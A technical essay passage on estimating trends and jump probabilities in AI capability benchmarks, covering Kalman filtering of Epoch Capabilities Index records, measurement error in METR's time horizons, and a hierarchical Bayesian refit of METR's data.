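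Chance is another possible explanation, since the variance of 12 jumps that are mostly error has a standard error of about half its value. Selecting only record-setters also lowers the variance, because it removes every negative jump from the series.

Epoch could calculate the margin of error for the difference between two models' scores from data it already has. Each of the 500 bootstrap versions contains a score for every model, so the margin is the spread of that difference across the versions. The published table gives intervals only for single models, so an analyst who has only that table must assume what share of the error is independent and check how much the results depend on that assumption.

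### The filter

The filter relies on the two equations of the simulated series, adjusted for the unequal gaps between records. Statisticians call this a local-level model with drift:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + g·Δₜ + wₜ

yₜ = xₜ + eₜ

Here Δₜ is the time since the last record, in months of 30 days, and g is the trend per month. The process noise wₜ now has variance q·Δₜ, and the error eₜ has a separate variance rₜ for each AI model, taken from the published intervals. The state-space model also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, as Epoch claims.

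The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, keeps two numbers: an estimate m of the current capability and its variance P. Each new record triggers a prediction and an update. The prediction moves the estimate along the trend and adds uncertainty for the time that has passed:

mₜ⁻ = mₜ₋₁ + g·Δₜ

Pₜ⁻ = Pₜ₋₁ + q·Δₜ

The minus sign marks a value calculated before the new score arrives. The update compares the score with the prediction. The difference is the surprise, vₜ = yₜ − mₜ⁻, and its variance is Sₜ = Pₜ⁻ + rₜ. The gain is the share of the surprise that goes into the estimate:

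Kₜ = Pₜ⁻ / Sₜ

mₜ = mₜ⁻ + Kₜ·vₜ

Pₜ = (1 − Kₜ)·Pₜ⁻

A precise score has a small rₜ, so the gain is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the score. An imprecise score moves it much less.

To see the steps, assume that half of the quoted error variance is independent. The best-fitting trend is then 1.16 points a month and the best-fitting q is 0.20. The filter starts at o1-mini's score, 136.64, with half its quoted variance, 1.18. Over the 3.2 months to o1, the trend adds 3.71 points, for a prediction of 140.35, and process noise raises the variance to 1.18 + 3.2 × 0.20 = 1.82. Half of o1's quoted variance is 0.36, so the gain is 1.82 / (1.82 + 0.36) = 0.83. The published score is 2.32 points above the prediction, and the estimate rises by 0.83 × 2.32 = 1.93 points to 142.28. The next two records work the same way:

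| | o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months since last record | 3.20 | 3.47 | 0.53 |
| Predicted capability | 140.35 | 146.31 | 146.09 |
| Variance of the prediction | 1.82 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Error variance of the score | 0.36 | 1.01 | 0.46 |
| Gain | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Published score | 142.67 | 144.63 | 147.06 |
| Surprise | +2.32 | −1.68 | +0.97 |
| New estimate | 142.28 | 145.47 | 146.64 |
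| Variance of the new estimate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

In the published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 2 points above o1, and o3, which came 16 days later, is another 2.4 points higher. In the filtered estimates, those jumps are 3.2 and 1.2 points, which fits the gaps of 104 and 16 days much better.

### Estimating backwards

The filter uses only scores published up to each date. A smoother runs backwards from the last record and also uses the later ones:

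mₜˢ = mₜ + (Pₜ / Pₜ₊₁⁻) × (mₜ₊₁ˢ − mₜ₊₁⁻)

The superscript s marks a smoothed value. If the next model turns out better than predicted, the formula raises the estimate for the current model too, and raises it more when that estimate is more uncertain.

The first three jumps are 6.03, 1.96 and 2.43 points in the published scores, and 4.3, 3.6 and 0.7 in the smoothed estimates. The first jump shrinks mostly because smoothing raises o1-mini from 136.64 to 137.77. That revision is doubtful, because o1-mini's lopsided interval suggests that its published score is more likely too high than too low. The filter assumes symmetrical errors, so it cannot account for this.

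Similarly, GPT-5 Pro came out two months after GPT-5 and scored only 0.29 points higher, so the smoother treats its score as low by chance and raises it from 150.29 to 151.67. But other models' scores suggest that the frontier did stall that autumn. GPT-5.1, released in November, scored 149.63, and Claude Opus 4.5, released eleven days later, scored 149.97. The series excludes both models because they didn't set records.

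### How much of the error is independent

The values of g and q above come from maximum likelihood. The filter supplies everything the calculation needs, because each surprise should be a draw from a normal distribution with variance Sₜ:

log-likelihood = −½ × sum of [ln(2πSₜ) + vₜ²/Sₜ]

Trying different values of g and q and keeping the pair with the highest total gives these estimates. The figures after ± are standard errors, and the jump variance is for the average gap of 53 days:

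| Share of quoted error variance that is independent | Trend, points a year | Variance of real jumps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 ± 3.3 | 2.8 |
| A quarter | 14.7 ± 2.1 | 0.97 |
| Half | 14.1 ± 1.4 | 0.35 |

The trend hardly depends on the assumption, but the variance of real jumps falls by a factor of eight from the first row to the last. If all the quoted error is independent, the best estimate of q is exactly zero. This is the boundary problem from the cost curves, and here it would mean a perfectly straight frontier.

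Even that extreme case fits the scores well. The squared surprises, each divided by its variance, sum to 10.5, close to the expected value of about 11. Compared with the model with no independent error, the likelihood is 11 times higher for this case and 7 times higher for the half-independent model. Much of this advantage comes from jumps whose sizes do not match the time between scores. The frontier apparently rose by 2.43 points in 16 days and by 2.01 in 23 days, but by only 0.29 in 61 days. A random walk without error is unlikely to produce that pattern.

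A factor of 7 or 11 is modest evidence, especially since selecting record-setters distorts the series. A perfectly straight frontier is also hard to believe because developers release models irregularly and some training runs turn out better than others. The quarter and half shares are therefore reasonable working assumptions rather than measurements.

### The chance of a seven-point jump

A jump of 7 points is about six months of progress at the current trend. Fitting a normal distribution to the 12 published jumps, ignoring measurement error, gives a 0.08% chance that the next record brings a jump that large. A Student t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, which has the same excess kurtosis as the published jumps, gives 0.33%, four times as much.

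Both figures depend heavily on the jump from o1-mini to o1. Without it, the normal fit gives about 1 in 18 million, and no t distribution can match the negative excess kurtosis of the other 11 jumps.

The filter gives the probability of a real jump in capability, excluding error in the scores. The table shows this probability for a gap of 53 days, calculated in two ways. The first uses only the best-fitting trend and process noise. The second averages over all possible values of both, weighted by how well they explain the scores, and treats every standard deviation of the process noise as equally likely before seeing the scores.

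| Share of error that is independent | Best-fitting values only | Averaged over possible values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19% | 1.5% |
| A quarter | 1 in 2.6 million | 0.4% |
| Half | practically zero | 0.2% |

The figures in the middle column are far too precise because they treat the variance of real jumps as known, though it is estimated from 12 noisy differences. With half the error independent, the best estimate of the standard deviation of a real jump is 0.6 points, which puts a 7-point jump more than 8 standard deviations above the trend. But the scores are also fairly compatible with a standard deviation of 1.5 or 2, and nearly all of the 0.2% comes from such values. The 0.2% also depends on the prior, and a prior that favours small standard deviations would lower it.

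The averaged figures fall as the share of independent error rises, because more of the apparent irregularity then counts as noise. They differ by a factor of about seven, while the best-fitting values differ by many orders of magnitude. The raw Student t fit gives 0.33%, which is within the range of the averaged figures, but only because of one jump, and the fit doesn't allow for measurement error or unequal gaps.

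The chance of a 7-point jump is much lower than Epoch's own forecast may suggest. The September table gives a 90% prediction interval for each future date, and for a frontier model released on 1 August 2026 its upper end is about 169.3, nearly 7 points above Claude Fable 5's 162.48. This doesn't imply an almost 5% chance of a 7-point jump, because the interval is for the new model's score on the index and includes errors that models share. In a bootstrap version that puts the new model at 169, Claude Fable 5 would usually be higher than 162.48 too, and the jump between them smaller than 7 points.

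### The bias from keeping only record-setters

A frontier series includes a model only if its score beats every earlier one, so it favours models whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose four laboratories release equally capable models, and the independent error in each score has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The highest of the four scores will on average be 1.3 points too high. The top of the index was about that crowded in mid-2026, when Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 161.06 and 162.48. Half of their quoted error variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks.

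The bias probably grows over time, because more laboratories now compete at the frontier and the newest scores have larger errors. A constant bias would raise every record equally and leave the trend unchanged. But if the first record in the series had no bias and the last had 1.3 points, the estimated trend would be about 0.75 points a year too steep. This error is within the standard errors of the filter's trend estimates, but more data would not remove it.

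Selection removes reversals from the series and also lengthens the gaps after lucky scores. After a lucky record, the next model must beat an inflated score, so a model that only matches the leader's true capability usually fails to enter.

Some scores are dropped before models are compared. Epoch takes each model's best score on each benchmark, according to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent refit of the index, so a model tested in ten configurations has more chances of a lucky score than one tested in two. Developers may also publish only their most flattering results. Epoch counters this by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report scores good or bad.

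One partial correction is to calculate the probability of each record score conditional on its beating the previous record. It changes little here. With half the error independent, for example, the filter already put GPT-5 Pro's chance of beating GPT-5's score of 150 at 99% before GPT-5 Pro's score was known. The missing information is in the models that failed to set records. A better approach is to choose models by a rule that ignores their scores, such as including every flagship release from the main laboratories, and to fit them all together, estimating how far each laboratory trails the frontier.

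### When the jump is real

With normal noise, the gain depends only on the variances and the gap between releases, so the filter adds the same fraction of a 7-point surprise to its estimate as it would of a 1-point surprise. Suppose the frontier really rises 7 points above trend in the release after Claude Fable 5 and stays there, with later records 47 days apart. If half the error is independent, the gain is about 0.32, so after the first score the filter attributes 2.2 of the 7 points to capability and treats the other 4.8 as error. The estimate reaches 3.8 points after the second score, 4.8 after the third and 5.6 after the fourth, nearly five months after the first. A warning system built on this filter would therefore be slow to detect a sudden jump in capability.

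A filter with heavy-tailed process noise responds faster. One version draws the noise from a mixture, so it is usually small but occasionally very large. If 1 release in 20 brings an extra real jump with a standard deviation of 5 points, then after a score 7 points above the prediction, the probability that a jump has occurred is about 98%, and the estimate rises by 6.5 points at once.

But that filter would react just as strongly to a faulty evaluation, because it assumes that all errors are ordinary noise. Suppose 1 score in 20 also has an extra error of the same size. After the same surprise, the two explanations are equally likely, at about 49% each, with the remaining 1% for an unlucky run of ordinary noise. The estimate rises by 3.4 points, which is far from what either explanation implies. A forecaster should therefore report both possibilities instead of their average.

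The next score usually shows whether the first surprise was a real jump or an error. If it is also 7 points above the old trend, the odds of a real jump rise to about 50 to 1. If it returns to the old trend, the first surprise was almost certainly an error. Testing the same model twice can distinguish the two sooner, provided the tests use different scaffolds and tasks.

Each new score triples the number of possible histories, so analysts merge similar histories or simulate a large sample of them. A Student t distribution works much like a mixture with a continuous range of variances instead of two, and it also needs simulation. With either method, a heavy tail on the error keeps extreme scores from moving the estimate, while a heavy tail on the process noise lets them move it.

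The 13 scores give no evidence that a model of the ECI needs heavy tails. The largest surprise relative to its expected size is GPT-5 Pro's low score, at 2.1 standard deviations, and 12 normal draws would include at least one that extreme more than a third of the time. But 13 scores are too few to rule out rare breakthroughs. If 1 release in 20 brought an extra surprise with a standard deviation of 5 points, 12 releases would include none about 54% of the time. Adding that assumption to the half-independent model raises the chance of a 7-point jump at the next record from practically zero to 0.8%, even with the trend and the ordinary process noise fixed at their best-fitting values.

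## METR's time horizons: correcting for error in human task times

Epoch's published margins describe error in the models' scores. METR's time horizons have a second source of error, because METR often knows only roughly how long its tasks take people. That error flattens the curve METR uses to estimate a model's horizon, and a flatter curve gives the strongest models longer horizons. When METR tried to remove the error in March 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, but it barely changed the horizons of earlier models, so it shrinks the jump to Opus 4.6 and affects forecasts of jumps.

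### How METR computes a horizon

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 157 are software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems from HCAST, and five are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench that METR rates at eight hours each. No task is longer than 30 hours.

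Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which means averaging their logarithms and converting back. Each AI model then attempts every task six or eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. For each model, METR fits the curve

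chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours and 70 minutes, imply a slope of about 0.6. The table compares that curve with a steeper one that has the same 50% horizon:

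| Task length | Chance of success, β = 0.6 | Chance of success, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 29% |

On the steeper curve, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours. The flatter curve also makes the 50% horizon harder to estimate. If Opus 4.6 succeeded 5 percentage points more often on tasks of around 12 hours, its 50% horizon would move to about 17 hours on the flatter curve and to less than 15 on the steeper one.

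Similar tasks provide overlapping evidence, so METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR calculates confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval.

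The number of tasks matters more than the number of attempts, because a model tends to pass or fail the same task every time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed on another third. In January 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (interval 32 to 106) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (interval 170 to 729).

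As with the ECI, models share part of this error. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon is overestimated. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon.

### How well METR knows the task lengths

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench whose lengths come from human timing and 66 whose lengths a researcher estimated. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks, which matter most for new models. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Those five may be the RE-Bench tasks, whose length METR set at eight hours because it gave people eight hours to work on them. If so, METR has no measured completion time for any task that long.

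The timed lengths are also rough. METR typically has about four attempts per task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), and it discards the failures. In its March analysis, METR estimated the noise in a single timed attempt from tasks that several people had completed. To estimate the noise in researchers' guesses, it used tasks that had both a guess and a later timing. Both errors are multiplicative, so their standard deviations are in natural logarithms:

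| Source of the task's length | Standard deviation of the error | 80% of recorded lengths are within |
|---|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | 2.7 times the true length |
| Two successful attempts | 0.55 | 2.0 times |
| Four successful attempts | 0.39 | 1.6 times |
| Researcher's estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 times |

METR rounds the first and last factors to 3 and 4. The rows for two and four attempts come from dividing the variance by the number of attempts.

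The true noise may be larger than METR's figure, a standard deviation of 1.05. That figure implies that 70% of estimates were within a factor of 3 of the timed lengths, but Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, recalls hearing that only 60% were. That would require a standard deviation of about 1.3, or about 50% more variance. The errors also have fatter tails than the normal distribution METR used. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student who analysed METR's raw timings, found that differences between people on the same task had an excess kurtosis of 8.2 even on a logarithmic scale, and that a Student t distribution fitted them much better. A few tasks are therefore likely to have very wrong lengths, which matters because there are only 31 long tasks.

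METR's task lengths may also be biased. Kwa and colleagues expect the lengths of long tasks to be too short, because fewer than half of the attempts at many of them succeed and people who are slow or get stuck drop out of the average. In the other direction, contractors who didn't know METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in it as the staff who maintain it. If the contractor-to-expert ratio were the same on every task, it would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the ratios between models unchanged, but a bias that grows with task length would change them. According to a METR note on the limits of time horizons, METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in the lengths of the untimed long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

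### How noise flattens a line

Errors-in-variables models deal with noise in the explanatory variable, which here is task length. Take a model whose true success rate is 80% on one-hour tasks and 60% on four-hour tasks, so it loses 10 points each time the length doubles. Suppose METR records half of the tasks as twice their true length and the other half as half their true length:

| Task | True length | Recorded length | Success rate |
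|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 80% |
| B | 1 hour | 2 hours | 80% |
| C | 4 hours | 2 hours | 60% |
| D | 4 hours | 8 hours | 60% |

The best straight line through the recorded lengths passes through 80% at 30 minutes, 70% at 2 hours and 60% at 8 hours. It falls only 5 points per doubling. The general rule for independent errors is

fitted slope = true slope × variance of true lengths / (variance of true lengths + variance of errors)

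Measured in doublings, the true lengths and the errors both have a variance of 1, so the slope halves. Statisticians call this attenuation.

The true and fitted lines both pass through the average, a 70% success rate at 2 hours, but the fitted line is flatter, so they diverge on either side of that point. The fitted line gives an 80% horizon of 30 minutes when the true value is 1 hour, and a 50% horizon of 32 hours when the true value is 8 hours.

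For a weaker model, with success rates of 40% and 20% on the same tasks, the fitted line instead underestimates the 50% horizon, giving 7.5 minutes when the true value is 30 minutes. The measured gap between the two models is 8 doublings instead of 4. Noise in task lengths can therefore exaggerate jumps in the horizon, whereas noise in a score adds a random amount to them.

METR's suite mostly avoids this stretching over the long run because its tasks range from about a second to 30 hours. If the lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their variance would be 11.2, and an error variance of 1.1 (the square of 1.05) on every task would reduce the slope by only 9%. That fits with Kwa and colleagues' finding that adding random noise to task lengths hardly changed the long-run trend. But the tasks between 1 and 30 hours largely determine where a frontier model's curve crosses 50%, and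 with the same even spread, their variance would be only 0.96. Among those tasks alone, the same error would reduce the slope by more than half.

Some errors in task length don't flatten the line. If a researcher sorts tasks into bins of 2, 4 and 8 hours, the true lengths scatter around each label, but the average success rate at each label still falls on the true line if that line is straight. This is Berkson error, while the error in the example, where recorded lengths scatter around true ones, is classical error. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's individual runs, classical error inflated one parameter of the curves by 5.8% or 10.9%, depending on the assumed size of the error, while Berkson error left it unchanged. Timing people produces classical error. A researcher's estimate probably contains both kinds, since a cautious guess for an unfamiliar task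 stays close to the typical length.

### Adding noise in order to remove it

SIMEX estimates the effect of noise by adding more noise to the data. In the four-task example, adding errors of variance 0.5 to the recorded lengths raises the 50% horizon from 32 hours to 64, and adding errors of variance 1 raises it to 128. Every extra 0.5 of variance doubles the horizon, so removing the original variance of 1 should halve the 32 hours twice, giving the true value of 8 hours.

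The extrapolation is exact here because the logarithm of the horizon rises in proportion to the error variance when the relationship is a straight line. METR used the same exponential rule for its S-shaped curves, where it is only an approximation. Its steps were:

1. Multiply each timed length by a random factor with log variance λ × 0.78²/n, where n is the number of successful attempts and λ sets how much noise to add. For estimated lengths, use λ × 1.05². Leave the tasks that take seconds unchanged.
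2. Create 200 such datasets for each value of λ and compute the horizon in each.
3. Fit the rule: horizon with added noise / observed horizon = e^(bλ).
4. Set λ to −1, which stands for data without noise, so that the corrected horizon is the observed horizon × e^(−b).

For Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon was 36% lower than the observed one. The rule then implies that doubling the noise multiplied the horizon by about 1.57 on average. But in individual datasets, adding about as much noise as METR thinks the data already contain raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

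The method assumes that METR knows the size of the noise and that all of it is classical. Barry's figure would imply that the noise variance is 50% larger than METR assumes for the estimated lengths. If it were 50% larger for all lengths, the same rule would cut the horizon to about 6 hours. If many of the estimates had Berkson error instead, the correction would be too large.

Noise did not substantially affect the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, because those models' curves cross 50% well within the range of the suite. It lowered the 80% horizons of models throughout the series, as in the four-task example. Overall, METR judges that correcting for noise might reduce frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. It suggests that the correction would increase 80% horizons by about 20%, with a range of 0 to 50%.

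A cruder check gave a smaller reduction. METR treated every task recorded as longer than 8 hours as taking exactly 8 hours, since it suspects that several of them truly take at least that long. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours. Long horizons therefore don't depend on a few greatly overestimated tasks. But the cap doesn't correct overestimates below 8 hours, such as a task recorded as 6 hours that truly takes 2.

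### Other reasons for a flat curve

The curve for Opus 4.6 is flat partly because of METR's fitting procedure, not only because of task lengths. Until 3 March 2026, the procedure penalised steep slopes, a form of regularisation, which statisticians use to avoid extreme estimates. METR had set the penalty too strong, which had the same effects as attenuation. Strong models' 50% horizons were too long, weak models' were too short, and 80% horizons were generally too short. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes.

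Failures on easy tasks also flatten the S-shaped curve, because a steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks and models occasionally fail them. METR tested this by counting every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

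METR therefore tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve. One caps the chance of success at 99.5%, one gives all models the same slope, and others fit a smooth line without assuming a formula. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most other models varied less.

METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting each model's results on it from the rest. The shared slope predicted best. Fitting a separate slope for each model apparently captures more noise than real differences between models.

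The shared slope is also the least sensitive to noise in task lengths, as METR found when it applied SIMEX to several methods:

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon before correction | After correction | After correction, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull (a survival curve) | 11.2 hours | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |
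| Same slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

The first column, apart from the top row, is worked out backwards from METR's percentage changes. The highest estimate is 43% above the lowest before the correction and 15% above it afterwards. This narrower gap is some evidence that noise in task lengths causes part of the disagreement between methods, but it is weaker than it looks because all four rows use the same tasks, the same assumed noise and the same extrapolation. SIMEX failed on one flexible method because some of the noisy datasets gave curves that never crossed 50%.

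### Five tasks that move the horizon

The last column of the table uses only tasks that METR keeps private. The instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving out those 34 tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, in either direction. It cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, even without a correction for noise.

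Most of that drop comes from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%. Anthropic, which makes both models, told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The scores seem legitimate to METR because these tasks reward optimisation, at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good.

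The private-only figure is therefore no more correct than the full one. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in either direction. It says that most of its alternative analyses fall within the confidence intervals.

METR's bootstrap intervals show how much the horizon would vary with a different draw of tasks, but they don't correct for noise in the recorded task lengths. Each bootstrap sample reuses the same lengths, so the noise flattens every refitted curve in the same way, and the whole interval can be too high.

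METR also warns that human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI model, so tasks of the same length would still vary somewhat in difficulty even if their times were measured perfectly. Joint Bayesian refits such as *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimate that variation directly.

### What this does to the latest jumps

The noise correction shortens the horizon of Opus 4.6 but not those of models before Opus 4.5, so it reduces the measured progress between them. METR's January estimate for GPT-5 was 214 minutes. The uncorrected estimate for Opus 4.6, 11 hours 59 minutes, is 3.4 times as long, a gain of 1.75 doublings. The corrected estimate, 7 hours 38 minutes, is 2.1 times as long, a gain of 1.1 doublings. Both ratios are approximate because the GPT-5 estimate predates the removal of the slope penalty. The difference of 0.65 doublings equals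 almost three months of progress at METR's trend since 2023, in which the horizon doubles every 131 days.

Unlike a lucky score, this error usually persists at the next release. The next model tends to be stronger, so its curve crosses 50% even closer to the end of the suite, and noise inflates its horizon at least as much. A Kalman filter with independent errors would count the inflation as real progress. The inflation would reverse only when METR added enough long tasks, and the reversal would then look like a downward revision of old models.

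Random error also grows as a model's time horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite. In METR's earlier suite, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's confidence interval ran from 28 to 94 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 110 to 1,268. On a logarithmic scale, the error variance for Opus 4.5 was about four times as large. With 31 such tasks in the current suite, that ratio fell to about 1.5. Opus 4.6 was already close to the current suite's limit. METR has called measurements above 16 hours unreliable since May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

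Both effects make recent jumps look larger than earlier ones, and errors of uneven size tend to raise excess kurtosis. As a rough illustration, suppose true jumps in the logarithm of the horizon are normal around the trend and the curve makes one in five of them 50% larger. The observed jumps then have an excess kurtosis of only about 0.5, which no record of this length could distinguish from zero. But the chance of a jump more than 3 standard deviations of the true jumps above trend rises from 0.13% to 0.56%, so a forecaster who checked only the kurtosis would miss a fourfold overestimate of the risk.

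Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR has begun to add them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Extending the suite further beyond current models reduces the inflation of their horizons. However, timing several people on a task that takes weeks is expensive. If METR has to estimate most of the new lengths, and its estimates are as noisy as before, the same problem will return as models approach the new limit.

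## METR's time horizons refitted as one hierarchical Bayesian model

Refitting METR's data with a single model of tasks, AI models and trend gives about the same recent growth rate as METR's own method, with the time horizon doubling every 4.3 months. Steady growth, accelerating growth and growth that levels off all fit the past data almost equally well, but their predicted dates for the same milestone differ by years. A joint model handles measurement error better than METR's two separate steps, but its assumptions about the trend can hide a real jump in capability.

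### Two steps or one

METR first fits its S-shaped curve to each AI model separately. In the calculation it set out in March 2026, one model's results never affect another's horizon. METR then regresses the logarithm of the horizons on release dates, and the slope gives the doubling time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) points out that this second step treats the estimated horizons as the true values.

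An ordinary regression gives every horizon the same weight, although the newest ones are the least certain and strongly influence the slope. Suppose ten AI models come out two months apart and the true horizon doubles every 4.3 months. If the last model's horizon is estimated at twice its true value, the fitted doubling time falls to 3.8 months.

An error of that size is quite possible. On its older task suite, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings.

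### The joint model

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, replaces both steps with one model made of three equations. The first applies the ECI's S-shaped formula to the chance that AI model j solves task i:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(xⱼ − bᵢ)))

Here xⱼ is the AI model's latent capability, bᵢ the task's difficulty and aᵢ the slope, which METR's version attaches to the AI model instead of the task. The second equation links difficulty to the human time tᵢ:

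bᵢ = c + κ·ln(tᵢ) + uᵢ

The random term uᵢ allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which METR's curve does not. The third equation is the trend:

xⱼ = f(release date) + vⱼ

The function f is a smooth curve, and vⱼ is how far AI model j's capability lies above or below it. The statistical model is hierarchical because all the uᵢ share one distribution, with standard deviation σ, and all the vⱼ share another, with standard deviation τ. The 50% horizon is the task length whose average difficulty equals the AI model's capability, so ln(h) = (xⱼ − c)/κ.

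The Bayesian fit produces thousands of draws, each a complete set of values that is plausible given the priors and the test results. AI coding assistants chose the priors. The post's author found the priors reasonable but did not test how much the results depend on them.

In the fitted model, tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations the factor is about 23, so a ten-minute task can be as hard for an AI model as a typical task of nearly four hours.

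*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar spread. It fitted the same kind of curve to METR's 170 older tasks and four other benchmarks without using the human times. The estimated difficulties accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. If METR's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 16 hours, the remaining 19% means that human times typically differ from those predicted from difficulty by a factor of about 4.

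*BRIDGE* still estimates the trend in a separate step. It takes the best AI model in each two-month window and finds a doubling time of about 6 months. Picking the best model favours lucky results, as with the record-setters in the ECI.

### Two models measured with different precision

The joint model pulls each AI model's capability towards the trend, and pulls hardest on those that METR measured least precisely. Statisticians call this partial pooling. If s is the standard deviation of the measurement error, the share of a deviation from the trend that survives is roughly

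weight = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Suppose AI models A and B come out when the trend predicts a horizon of 2 hours, and both measure 4 hours. METR's old suite measured A as precisely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and B as precisely as Claude Opus 4.5. Real capabilities scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Standard deviation of the error, in doublings | 0.45 | 0.89 |
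| Weight on the measurement | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Pooled estimate | 2 h 56 min | 2 h 22 min |

Both scores lie one doubling above the trend. The model keeps just over half of that doubling for A and a quarter for B, because B's high score is more likely to be luck.

Pooling also makes the trend less sensitive to measurement error. In the earlier example with ten AI models, suppose METR measured the first nine as precisely as A and the last as precisely as B. With pooling, an error of one doubling in the last horizon lowers the estimated doubling time from 4.3 to 4.0 months, instead of to 3.8. The shared slope that did best in METR's tests is a related form of pooling.

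The estimates depend on what the scores are pulled towards. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies the same formula to the capability scores behind a price index for AI services. It estimates that quality-adjusted prices fall by 0.75 log points a year when each score is pulled towards the average of AI models that entered the market in the same month. The estimate is 0.79 when the scores are pulled towards a linear trend and 0.63 when they are pulled towards the average of all AI models.

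### Four trends that fit the same past

The LessWrong post fits the joint model with four versions of the capability trend. With a linear trend, the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic trend adds acceleration, a power law can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating trend levels off. Under the linear trend, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), which is close to METR's own trend since 2023.

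The table shows when each trend reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years of human work, a threshold from the AI Futures forecasts for an automated coder:

| Trend | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
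| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

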